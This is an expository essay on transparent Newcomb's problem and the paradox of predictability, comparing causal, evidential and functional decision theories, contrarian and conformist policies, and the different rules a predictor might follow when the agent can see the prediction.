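# Predictions the agent can see: transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and the limits of reliable prediction

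## Predictors, acts and policies

Decision theory studies how an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) ought to choose, given its beliefs and aims. Some of its hardest problems involve a second party who predicts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Usually the agent has to choose without knowing the prediction, but in a smaller family of problems it finds out first. A prediction is visible if it reaches the agent before the choice, either directly or through its effects. Visible predictions are awkward because the agent can react to them. Someone who learns that a predictor expects them to turn left can turn right instead, and it is unclear how anyone could predict such a person reliably.

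These problems descend from one that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent, forecast its choice and set the contents of the opaque box, putting in $1,000,000 if it expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) both use this figure.

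| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box compares average payoffs. If the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent takes both, there is a 1% chance of finding the million, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

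The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already gone, so nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. The agent gains an extra $1,000 either way, regardless of the predictor's record.

After Martin Gardner devoted a column in *Scientific American* to Newcomb's problem, 148 readers wrote in with solutions, which Nozick sorted for him in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the predictor could not exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction. That last objection is hard to sustain when the box is opaque, but it becomes much stronger when the agent can see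 inside.

The conflict arises even when the predictor's accuracy is far below 99%. If R is the chance of a correct prediction, taking one box has the higher average payoff when R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, or when R is above 0.5005. Nozick thought that nobody would be tempted by one box at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees, and notes that many philosophers have been content to discuss the problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten.

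### Looking first

One of Gardner's correspondents, a physicist, suggested that the opaque box may be neither full nor empty until the agent opens it. Nozick answered with a variant in which the far side of the box is transparent and someone else has been looking into it for a week. He saw no reason to think this changed the decision problem. The contents are settled whether or not a third party knows them.

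In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and so knows whether the million is there. The argument for one-boxing in the original problem relied on the choice being evidence about hidden contents. An agent who sees the million already knows that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so the choice provides no further evidence about the contents.

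Seeing inside the second box also lets the agent defy the prediction deliberately. In the original problem an agent might turn out to have defied the prediction, but it could not set out to do so, because it did not know what the prediction was. In the transparent problem, an agent that takes both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty makes the prediction wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues represent the change by adding one arrow to their causal diagram, from the prediction to the decision, because the prediction causally influences what the agent does only in the transparent problem.

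An agent who knows enough about how a predictor works can infer the prediction without being shown it. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, plays the game with a graduate student in philosophy. Cassandra asked the student only whether she studied philosophy. The student's classmates, sitting in the audience, have just jeered at a contestant who took one box. So she can work out that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, that Cassandra knows this, and that the opaque box is therefore empty. Neal concludes that she is in effect playing with two transparent boxes.

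### Acts and policies

An act is what the agent does on a particular occasion, such as taking one box or taking both. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. MacDermott and colleagues call these the decision and the decision rule. The distinction makes no difference in the opaque problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant and a policy amounts to a single act. We need it when the agent can see the prediction, because the question of what the agent will do may have no answer until we specify what it will see.

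On the simplest reading of the transparent boxes, a full box means the predictor predicted "one box", and an empty box means it predicted "both". Authors differ over exactly which fact about the agent determines whether the predictor fills the box. The agent may see a full box or an empty one, and in each case can take one box or both, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 deterministic policies.

| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Which prediction comes true if shown |
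|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | takes one, gets $1,000,000 | takes one, gets $0 | "one box" only |
| Always two-box | takes both, gets $1,001,000 | takes both, gets $1,000 | "both" only |
| Conformist | takes one, gets $1,000,000 | takes both, gets $1,000 | either |
| Contrarian | takes both, gets $1,001,000 | takes one, gets $0 | neither |

A shown prediction is consistent, or a fixed point, if the agent's policy then makes it true. The two constant policies have one fixed point each. The conformist policy, which is to do whatever was predicted, has two, so the predictor is right whichever way it fills the box. The contrarian policy, which is to do the opposite, has none. Nobody would follow it for the money when the box is empty, since that means taking only the empty box and leaving a thousand dollars behind. It matters because a predictor that has to show its prediction cannot be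 right about a contrarian, however much it knows.

If the agent tosses a coin to decide, MacDermott and colleagues treat the result as one more thing the agent observes. There are then four possible observations (full and heads, full and tails, and so on) and sixteen deterministic policies instead of four, but each policy is still a fixed rule from observations to acts. Nozick instead stipulated that a predictor who foresees a random choice leaves the box empty.

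A single occasion reveals only part of an agent's policy, because the agent sees either a full box or an empty one. An agent who always takes one box and a conformist behave identically when the box is full. To tell them apart, we would have to know what each would have done if it had been empty.

### Three theories of choice

The main theories of rational choice agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use, which is easiest to see by comparing what each theory holds fixed when the agent imagines each possible act.

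The notation follows MacDermott and colleagues. U is the agent's utility, which we can equate with dollars, and E[U | …] is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. D is the agent's decision, d is one of the available acts, and Obs is what the agent has observed before deciding. The operator do(…), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an outside intervention that sets a variable to a value. The variable's effects change to match, but its causes stay the same.

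**Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells the agent to choose the act with the best causal effects. The agent picks the d that maximises

E[U | do(D = d), Obs].

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, including the prediction. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an older formulation by Robert Stalnaker, in which the agent should ask how probable it is that the prediction would have been "one box" if the agent were to take one box. Since the act has no influence on the prediction, this is just the probability that the prediction was "one box", which is the same for both acts.

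**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. The formula is

E[U | D = d, Obs],

with no do. The agent supposes that it has learned of its own act, and lets that information bear on everything it has not already observed. In the opaque problem, learning that one is a one-boxer is excellent evidence of a million dollars, and the sums come out at $990,000 against $11,000. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* locates the whole difference in how the two camps describe the possible states of the world: a follower of EDT wants states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, a follower of CDT wants states that are causally independent of them.

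In Gardner's column, Nozick argued against reasoning from evidence with the example of a man who knows that one of two men is his father. One carried a gene that kills its carriers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but reasons that choosing baseball would be a sign that his father is the healthy man. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The father's identity was settled long ago, and the son's choice of career only affects what he should believe about it.

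**Functional decision theory (FDT)** grew out of the thought that a predictor is unlike a gene in one respect that matters. The gene contains no model of the son's reasoning. The predictor does contain a model of the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, yet it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different sum while the other stays as it is. An agent following FDT therefore chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In the version of MacDermott and colleagues it maximises

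E[U | do(decision rule)],

where the decision rule is the agent's whole policy and the do reaches everything that depends on it logically as well as causally. The prediction is among those things, so in the opaque problem FDT leads to one box, with the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT. (In Yudkowsky and Soares's own formula the agent sets only its output for the sight it has actually had, though they say that they prefer a version ranging over policies.)

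The last formula contains no Obs. An updateless agent judges a policy by its value before any observation, without conditioning on what it has since seen. The idea goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which treats an agent as a program choosing what to return on a given input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a later form as a procedure. Before receiving any input, the agent works out the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When the input arrives, the agent returns the output that the mapping assigns to it.

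Updatelessness is the part of FDT that matters most when the prediction is visible. Followers of CDT and EDT include the sight of a full box in Obs, so the million is certain under either act and they take the extra thousand. A follower of FDT compares whole policies using what it knew before seeing the box, and takes one box. Philosophers dispute which choice is rational. One-boxing here does not require FDT's unusual notion of dependence, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, because an updateless version of CDT would also take one box. The two theories differ in other cases. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection) against a program with identical source code, updateless CDT defects and FDT cooperates.

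FDT needs a theory of logical dependence, and nobody has worked one out. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable account of how an agent could find out what would change if its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps their largest open problem.

### What "reliable" can mean

"99% accurate" could refer to any of several properties, which differ when the agent can see the prediction. So far this report has treated them as one.

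A predictor's reliability may be a track record, such as 99% of its past predictions having come true. Most statements of the problem introduce the predictor this way, but such a record doesn't show that the predictor can identify one-boxers. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 past players took both boxes. A predictor that wrote "both" every time, without looking at anyone, would have a 99% record but would have been wrong about every one-boxer, so one-boxing would earn nothing.

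The one-box argument depends on a success rate for each act: the predictor was right about 99% of those who take one box, and about 99% of those who take both. Neal stipulates these rates and adds a condition that many authors leave unstated, that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change them in the agent's own case. Seeing what is in the box violates this condition. If the box is full, the probability that the prediction was right is 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both, whatever happened to the previous thousand players. A contrarian is a more serious problem, because the predictor's success rate for that agent is zero for each act. MacDermott and colleagues stress that this has nothing to do with backward causation. The statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where this agent takes one box is false of a contrarian.

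"Reliable" may also mean correct about what the agent would have done. The predictor then predicts part of the agent's policy, such as what it would do on seeing a full box, and can be right even if the agent never sees one. MacDermott and colleagues recommend understanding accurate prediction this way, as tracking the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. This kind of reliability is harder to check from outside, because an agent facing an empty box doesn't show what it would have done with a full one. A checker would need some other access to the policy, such as reading the agent's source code or running a copy of the agent. But a contrarian can't undermine this kind of reliability, because the predictor can always correctly predict that a contrarian would take both boxes on seeing a full one.

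## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

A machine that follows a contrarian policy is easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one.

Suppose the prediction comes from an intelligence like the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later, this intelligence ought to know which light will come on. But any prediction it feeds into the box will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

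### An equation with no solution

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the paradox to a few lines of algebra. A predictor has to write a number P, either 0 or 1, on a slip of paper. At a later time the device performs an action A, which is also either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if

P = A.

Now add two conditions. The device learns P before it acts, and its wiring ensures that

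A = not-P.

Putting these together, the predictor needs a P for which

P = not-P,

and there isn't one. If the slip says 0 the device outputs 1, and if the slip says 1 it outputs 0.

More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. Suppose it understands the device perfectly and knows that it will itself write 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It can then work out that it will write 0 and the device will output 1. But it still can't write the correct number, because writing 1 would make the device output 0.

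A device can do the opposite of what is predicted without free will or randomness. A two-line program can take the prediction as input and output 1 if it is 0, or 0 if it is 1. Harel (2026) accordingly holds in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that the way predictions change the behaviour they describe is only contingently special to human beings.

People can follow the policy too. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, proposed an experiment to prove it. A predictor guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied a perfectly informed announcement at least once.

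An outsider who keeps silent can predict the device. Rummens and Cuypers imagine an observer outside the universe who makes a separate prediction, P*. This observer has three equations (one giving P, one giving A, and P* = A) and three unknowns, so there is always a solution. The predictor inside the universe has three equations but only two unknowns, because its prediction is P. The laws already fix both P and A, and nothing guarantees that they match.

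A bystander inside the universe can predict the device just as well by reading the slip and writing the opposite number in a notebook the device never sees. Most scientific prediction is similar, because the prediction has little or no effect on what it predicts. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but astronomers can safely ignore it.

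A contrarian can't act against a prediction it has no way of finding out. And if two people announce different predictions to a device with only two possible outputs, one of them will be right. Scriven's general rule is that a contrarian can falsify at most one fewer predictor than it has options.

### How many announcements can come true

The contrarian is one case of a more general problem. Let f be the agent's policy, so that the agent does f(P) when it sees the prediction P. The predictor then has to solve

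P = f(P).

The solutions are the fixed points from the previous section: one for each constant policy, two for the conformist and none for the contrarian.

Rummens and Cuypers call the conformist mechanism "fatalist" and regard it as an exception. They say they have no general theory of when a prediction is possible, but they expect equations of this form to usually have no solution. However, three of the four policies allow at least one true announcement, which suggests otherwise.

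The same holds with more options. If there are n possible acts, there are n^n policies. A policy that falsifies every announcement must respond to each with one of the n − 1 other acts, so (n − 1)^n policies have no fixed point. Their share is a quarter when n is 2 and about 30% when n is 3, and it rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Most policies therefore have a fixed point however many options there are. An agent can react to predictions and still be predictable, though these counts don't show how common each policy is among real agents.

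Rummens and Cuypers think that people often react to predictions conditionally. Someone might go along with a prediction until they learn that the predictor is using it to manipulate them, and then do the opposite. So whether an announced prediction can come true depends on what else the person knows. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions, and they think it is compatible with determinism.

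The conformist raises a different difficulty, because a predictor that aims only at accuracy has no reason to choose one announcement over the other. Ismael gives the example of asking an oracle, "what is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever the oracle displays will be correct, so it can choose its answer freely.

If you will do whatever I predict, I can control what you do by announcing a prediction. In the transparent Newcomb problem, I could choose whether you left with $1,000,000 or $1,000. My predictions would always be right, but this would show at most that I knew you would conform. What a conformist finds in the box depends on how the predictor decides whether to fill it, which the next section discusses.

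An announcer that is willing to be wrong has as much power over a contrarian as over a conformist. To make the red light come on, it announces green. But its long run of failed predictions looks suspicious, whereas an announcer steering a conformist appears to be an excellent forecaster.

### Predictions that nobody announces

Scriven regarded the problem with announcing a prediction to its subject as familiar. Psychologists, he wrote, had rarely supposed that they could always tell people what they would do without being proved wrong, and they could simply keep the prediction to themselves. His own claim was that in some cases no prediction would be correct, even if it were kept secret.

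Suppose the agent has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to draw the same conclusions. If the information implied that the agent would choose some act, the agent could work this out and choose a different one. Scriven concluded that the information must either imply something false or imply nothing about the choice. He called this an essential unpredictability and compared it to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain formal systems always contain a formula they cannot prove. He thought that learning more about the agent would make some new predictions possible, but that nobody could ever make all of them.

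Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in this argument. The predictor has to work through the agent's calculations and the agent has to duplicate the predictor's, so how much computing each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument requires that both can finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the compatibility premise.

They saw no reason to accept it. For any agent there may be a predictor with enough computing power to finish its calculation, and for any predictor there may be an agent with enough power to duplicate that calculation, but it doesn't follow that some predictor and agent can both finish when they face each other. If only the predictor finishes, the agent never finds out what it has to defy, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, and its failure shows only that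 it needed more computing power.

Lewis and Richardson considered whether Scriven could avoid the problem by giving the agent unlimited time. They argued that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Either both would eventually finish, making the compatibility premise true after all, or both would calculate for ever. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

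Their objection seems to me to succeed against secret predictions, but it doesn't apply to the device with two lights. That device doesn't have to duplicate anyone's reasoning, because it receives the prediction and needs only one step to reverse it. Rummens and Cuypers explicitly require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a definite time, early enough for the device to respond. A much faster predictor could still be right if it could wait until the device had no time to react, but they reply that this would hardly count as predicting. Ismael agrees that causal order is what matters. The prediction reaches the device before the device acts, however much time and computing power the predictor has.

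Rummens and Cuypers also think Scriven confused two questions: whether the available information implies what the agent will do, and whether a particular predictor can derive that conclusion and state it without making it false. In a deterministic world, the full information always implies the act, even when the predictor can't correctly announce it.

Lewis and Richardson's point does matter when an agent infers the prediction instead of being shown it. The philosophy student in the previous section could work out Cassandra's prediction because Cassandra's method was simple. If Cassandra had studied her in detail, the student would have had much more to calculate and might not have finished in time.

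### Turing's proof and the laws of nature

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a result in the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will halt, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if it was predicted to halt, and halt if it was predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

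According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers concludes that the paradox doesn't require the predictor to reveal its prediction or to be part of the universe. If the device can run the predictor's algorithm, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. An observer outside the universe who relies on the same algorithm will then be wrong too.

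Takács infers that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. That can't be right, since anyone can predict a program that always outputs 1. In the passage Takács quotes, Gijsbers claims only that prediction will not succeed in general.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, raises a more serious objection to Gijsbers. The halting problem is about what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the paradox of predictability concerns an event at a known time, such as which light will be on at noon. We can find out what a program will have done after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps.

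I think Turing's proof and the paradox share a construction, in which something consults a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite, but the paradox doesn't depend on Turing's result. A device that can see the prediction doesn't need to run the predictor's algorithm. If the prediction is hidden, the device has to finish running that algorithm before noon, which again raises Lewis and Richardson's question of who can finish.

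Other philosophers have used the paradox to draw conclusions about the laws of nature. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael 2016) argues that the freedom to act against any announced prediction is compatible with deterministic laws. *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (Dorst 2022) explains that Ismael then held that laws summarise what happens rather than make it happen. On this view, the summary has to cover all of history, including the failed prediction. So a predictor that reasoned correctly from the initial conditions to a false prediction can't have been using the true summary.

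By 2019 Ismael had a different explanation, which was that a predictor inside the universe can't know enough about the universe's current state. In Newtonian physics, even a very long list of past facts settles what happens next only if it is complete, because an unlisted force might intervene. No amount of observation can guarantee that the list is complete. In special relativity, influences that couldn't have reached the predictor when it made its prediction can still reach the device by the time it acts.

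Dorst replies that the predictor might guess the missing facts and be right by luck. It could then calculate correctly from true information, and the device would still have to make the prediction false. Dorst therefore defends Ismael's earlier view of laws, but accepts that it solves the paradox only if future events do not yet exist.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, deny that the paradox gives us any reason to rule out a perfect predictor inside the universe. They compare it to telling someone, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you have heard this you will not have eggs." That statement contradicts itself whatever the laws of physics are. Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but would still like an explanation of why. For decision theory, the contradiction is enough to show that no real situation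 could combine a contrarian with an infallible visible prediction, because P = not-P has no solution.

### Announcing a probability

Perhaps the predictor could avoid being wrong by announcing a probability. Let q be the announced probability that the device will output 1, and let f(q) be the actual probability that it outputs 1 after seeing q. The announcement is accurate if

q = f(q).

If f is continuous, so that it never jumps, at least one accurate announcement exists. The difference f(q) − q can't be negative when q is 0 or positive when q is 1, because the probability f(q) lies between 0 and 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some q, and that value of q is an accurate announcement. For example, if the device responds with f(q) = 1 − q, an announcement of 1/2 is accurate.

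Scriven claimed that a contrarian could falsify statistical predictions as easily as individual ones. If the predictor says the contrarian will choose from some set of options r% of the time, the contrarian chooses from it (100 − r)% of the time. This works for every value of r except 50, a case Scriven overlooked.

An accurate announcement may exist but be hard to make. Suppose f stays at 1 until q reaches 0.49, falls in a straight line to 0 at q = 0.51, and stays there. An announcement of 0.5 is accurate, but if the predictor announces 0.49 by mistake, the device outputs 1 every time.

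If f jumps, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose the device outputs 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Announcing 0 makes the device certain to output 1, and announcing 1 makes it certain to output 0. Any value in between is also wrong, because the device's output is certain for every q.

Elections can produce the same kind of jump. The social scientist Herbert Simon had argued that a pollster could publish an exact forecast of the vote by allowing for the effect of publishing it. Scriven replied that this can fail if voters react to who is ahead. Suppose a candidate will get 54% of the vote unless a forecast shows her winning, in which case supporters making up 7% of the electorate will switch sides. Any forecast above 50% will produce a result of 47%, and any other forecast will produce 54%, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3% would switch, a forecast of 51% would come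 true. Some voters may switch not because they are contrarians but because they want to show support for a candidate without wanting her to win.

Randomising can restore consistency at a jump. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When asked whether a program has more than a 1/2 chance of outputting 1, the oracle must answer yes if the chance is above 1/2 and no if it is below. If the chance is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

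Take a program that asks the oracle this question about itself, outputs 0 if the answer is yes and outputs 1 if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle says yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the program would be more likely than not to output 1, so the oracle would have to say yes every time and r would be 1. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time and r would be 0. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, where the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the argument about continuous functions to cases like this one and shows that a single oracle can answer consistently about all such programs.

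The oracle is consistent only if the program is assessed before it receives the answer. Once the program receives "yes", it will certainly output 0, and once it receives "no", it will certainly output 1. Every answer is therefore wrong if judged as a prediction of what the program does next.

An accurate announcement of 50% also wouldn't give us the reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a probability of 50% happen half the time, and likewise for every other probability. If everyone decides whether to take one box by tossing a fair coin, a forecaster who says "50%" about each of them is perfectly calibrated. But the argument for one-boxing requires predictions that distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers, and this forecast is the same for both.

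The predictor also has to turn its forecast into a decision about whether to fill the box. Suppose it fills the box half the time, whatever the agent is going to do, and the agent can't see inside. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000. One-boxing is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and this one is right half the time.

### When the device can misread the prediction

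So far the device has always read the prediction correctly. Suppose instead that it does so with probability s and otherwise reads the opposite of what the display says. It still does the opposite of whatever it reads, so when it misreads the prediction, it does what was predicted. The predictor is therefore right only when the device misreads, which happens with probability 1 − s.

If the device reads the display correctly 99% of the time, the predictor is right 1% of the time. At s = 1/2 the device gets no information from the display, and the predictor is right half the time. For the predictor to be right 99% of the time, the device would have to misread the display 99% of the time, and it would then behave almost like a conformist.

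The formula also applies to a prediction that occasionally leaks. Suppose a contrarian sees the prediction with probability s and otherwise takes its default action. A predictor who knows the default action can predict it every time and be right with probability 1 − s. If the prediction leaks once in a hundred times, the predictor is right 99% of the time, even though it is wrong every time the contrarian sees the prediction.

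## Transparent Newcomb: which rule the predictor can follow

An agent facing two glass boxes learns the prediction by looking, so a contrarian can falsify it. How much this limits the predictor's reliability depends on what it must foresee before it puts in the million. It could require that the agent will take one box, or that the agent would take one box if it saw a full box. These conditions are equivalent in the opaque problem, but with transparent boxes one can be true and the other false.

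### Two wordings

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published an early version of the problem in 1978. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) retells it without the details Meacham considers inessential. The predictor puts a million dollars in the first box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, and the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues find the same wording in work by David Gauthier (1989) and Frank Arntzenius (2008).

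Under the unconditional rule, the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent will actually take one box. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* also uses this rule, in a game show where the predictor is an AI bot. A contestant called Fred finds a million dollars in his left box and takes only that box. Gallow doesn't say what Fred would have done if the box had been empty. If he would have taken both boxes, the bot could have left it empty and still been right.

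In Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the predictor instead fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Yudkowsky and Soares also use this version, and MacDermott and colleagues follow them and Drescher. This rule is conditional because it concerns how the agent would respond to a specified observation.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, explains the extra words. No predictor can follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent, since some agent might be a contrarian. The rule works for the other three policies, and it fails only if the problem also promises that the predictor will be right about any agent it faces.

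### Four policies and three rules

A conditional rule depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do on seeing either a full box (the full-box rule) or an empty one (the empty-box rule). *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* works out what an agent with each of the four deterministic policies would find under both rules. The table adds the unconditional rule and assumes that the predictor makes no mistakes.

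| Policy | Unconditional rule | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | full box, $1,000,000 | full box, $1,000,000 | full box, $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | empty box, $1,000 | empty box, $1,000 | empty box, $1,000 |
| Conformist | full box, $1,000,000, or empty box, $1,000 | full box, $1,000,000 | empty box, $1,000 |
| Contrarian | neither a full nor an empty box fits | empty box, $0 | full box, $1,001,000 |

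Under the full-box rule, the contrarian would take both boxes on seeing a full box, so the predictor follows its rule exactly by leaving the box empty. The contrarian then sees an empty box, takes only that one and gets nothing.

Under the empty-box rule, the same contrarian gets more than anyone else. If it saw that the box was empty, it would take only that box, so the predictor puts in the million. The contrarian then sees the million and takes both boxes. Again the predictor has made no mistake, because it predicted only what the contrarian would do on seeing an empty box, and the contrarian never saw one.

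The conformist's winnings also depend on the rule. It would take one box if the box were full and both if it were empty, so it wins a million under the full-box rule and a thousand under the empty-box rule. The unconditional rule does not determine how much the conformist wins unless someone adds a further instruction.

Each of the two constant policies gets the same amount in every column, so all three rules describe the same game if the players are imagined as committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers. This may be why the difference in wording is easy to miss.

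A few mistakes by the predictor change the sums only slightly. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whatever the agent's policy. Then under the full-box rule the two constant policies average $990,000 and $11,000, as they do in the opaque problem. The other two average:

- conformist: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- contrarian: 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010

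MacDermott and colleagues calculate an average of $990,010 for an agent that has bound itself to take one box if the second box is full, and is free to take the thousand if it isn't. This conformist averages $10 more than the constant one-boxer because it picks up $1,000 in the one game in a hundred where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. If the predictor is equally accurate under the empty-box rule, the contrarian averages $990,990 and the conformist $10,990.

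Arbital deliberately keeps the predictor fallible. If it could never be wrong, the description of the problem would rule out taking both boxes after seeing a full one. To evaluate that action, EDT would have to condition on an event of probability zero, for which the ordinary formula for conditional probability gives no answer. The full-box rule lets the predictor deal with every policy but leaves this second difficulty, which a small chance of error removes.

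### Banning the contrarian

Meacham keeps the unconditional rule but bars anyone whose disposition would make correct prediction impossible, such as the contrarian. The conformist is still allowed to play, and the predictor would be right about them either way. For this case, Meacham supposes that the predictor is stingy and puts nothing in the box.

With these two stipulations, the unconditional column of the table has no gaps. Only the agent who takes one box whatever it sees gets the million. A conformist gets $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 under the full-box rule. So to get the million, an agent has to be willing to leave $1,000 beside an empty box under Meacham's version, but not under the full-box rule.

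The ban does not weaken Meacham's argument, which compares followers of CDT with followers of EDT. Both take two boxes whatever they see, so the ban applies to neither group. But it would seriously restrict a general account of visible predictions, as another of Meacham's cases shows.

In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. Meacham excludes anyone who would bet on the Red Sox if told "you will win" and on the Yankees if told "you will lose".

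Suppose the Yankees are going to win the next game. If the predictor tells this bettor "you will win", the bettor backs the Red Sox and loses. If it says "you will lose", the bettor backs the Yankees and wins, so neither announcement can come true. But if the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would come true. The same disposition is therefore contrarian before some games and conformist before others, depending on a result that the bettor doesn't know.

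Someone with the opposite disposition backs the Yankees on hearing "you will win" and the Red Sox on hearing "you will lose". If the Red Sox are going to win, neither prediction would come true. Since either team might win, the predictor can be sure of being right only about people who back the same team whatever they hear. In this case, a ban on dispositions that make the set-up impossible excludes everyone whose bet depends on the prediction.

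Enforcing the ban on contrarians is also a problem, because the organisers have to know what each applicant would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. A predictor with that information could follow the full-box rule and let everybody play.

The ban does have one advantage: the prediction is still about what the agent will actually do, so anyone watching can check it.

### Why the prediction should depend on the policy

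MacDermott and colleagues recommend that an accurate prediction should track the agent's policy and not its act. The full-box rule is an instance of this general principle, because the agent's response to a full box is one part of its policy.

They represent the idea with a mechanised causal graph, which has two levels. The lower level contains the prediction, the decision and the agent's utility. Arrows run from the prediction and the decision to the utility, since both affect how much money the agent gets. The upper level contains a mechanism for each of these variables. A mechanism is itself a variable, and it fixes the probability of each value of its lower-level variable, given the lower-level variables with arrows into it. The decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. An arrow from the policy to the prediction's mechanism represents the predictor's insight into the agent.

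In the opaque problem, this arrow explains why the prediction and the act tend to match even though neither causes the other. A simpler diagram could also explain this with a single "predisposition" that causes both. Separate mechanisms have an advantage when the boxes are transparent and the graph needs another arrow, from the prediction to the decision. The predisposition then can't be just a tendency to take one box or both, because what the agent does depends on what it sees.

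We can still work through the graph in order after adding the new arrow. For example, under the full-box rule, the predictor works out that an agent with the contrarian's policy would take both boxes if it saw the box full, so it leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and, following its policy, takes one box. Each step depends only on earlier steps, and no arrow leads back to the policy.

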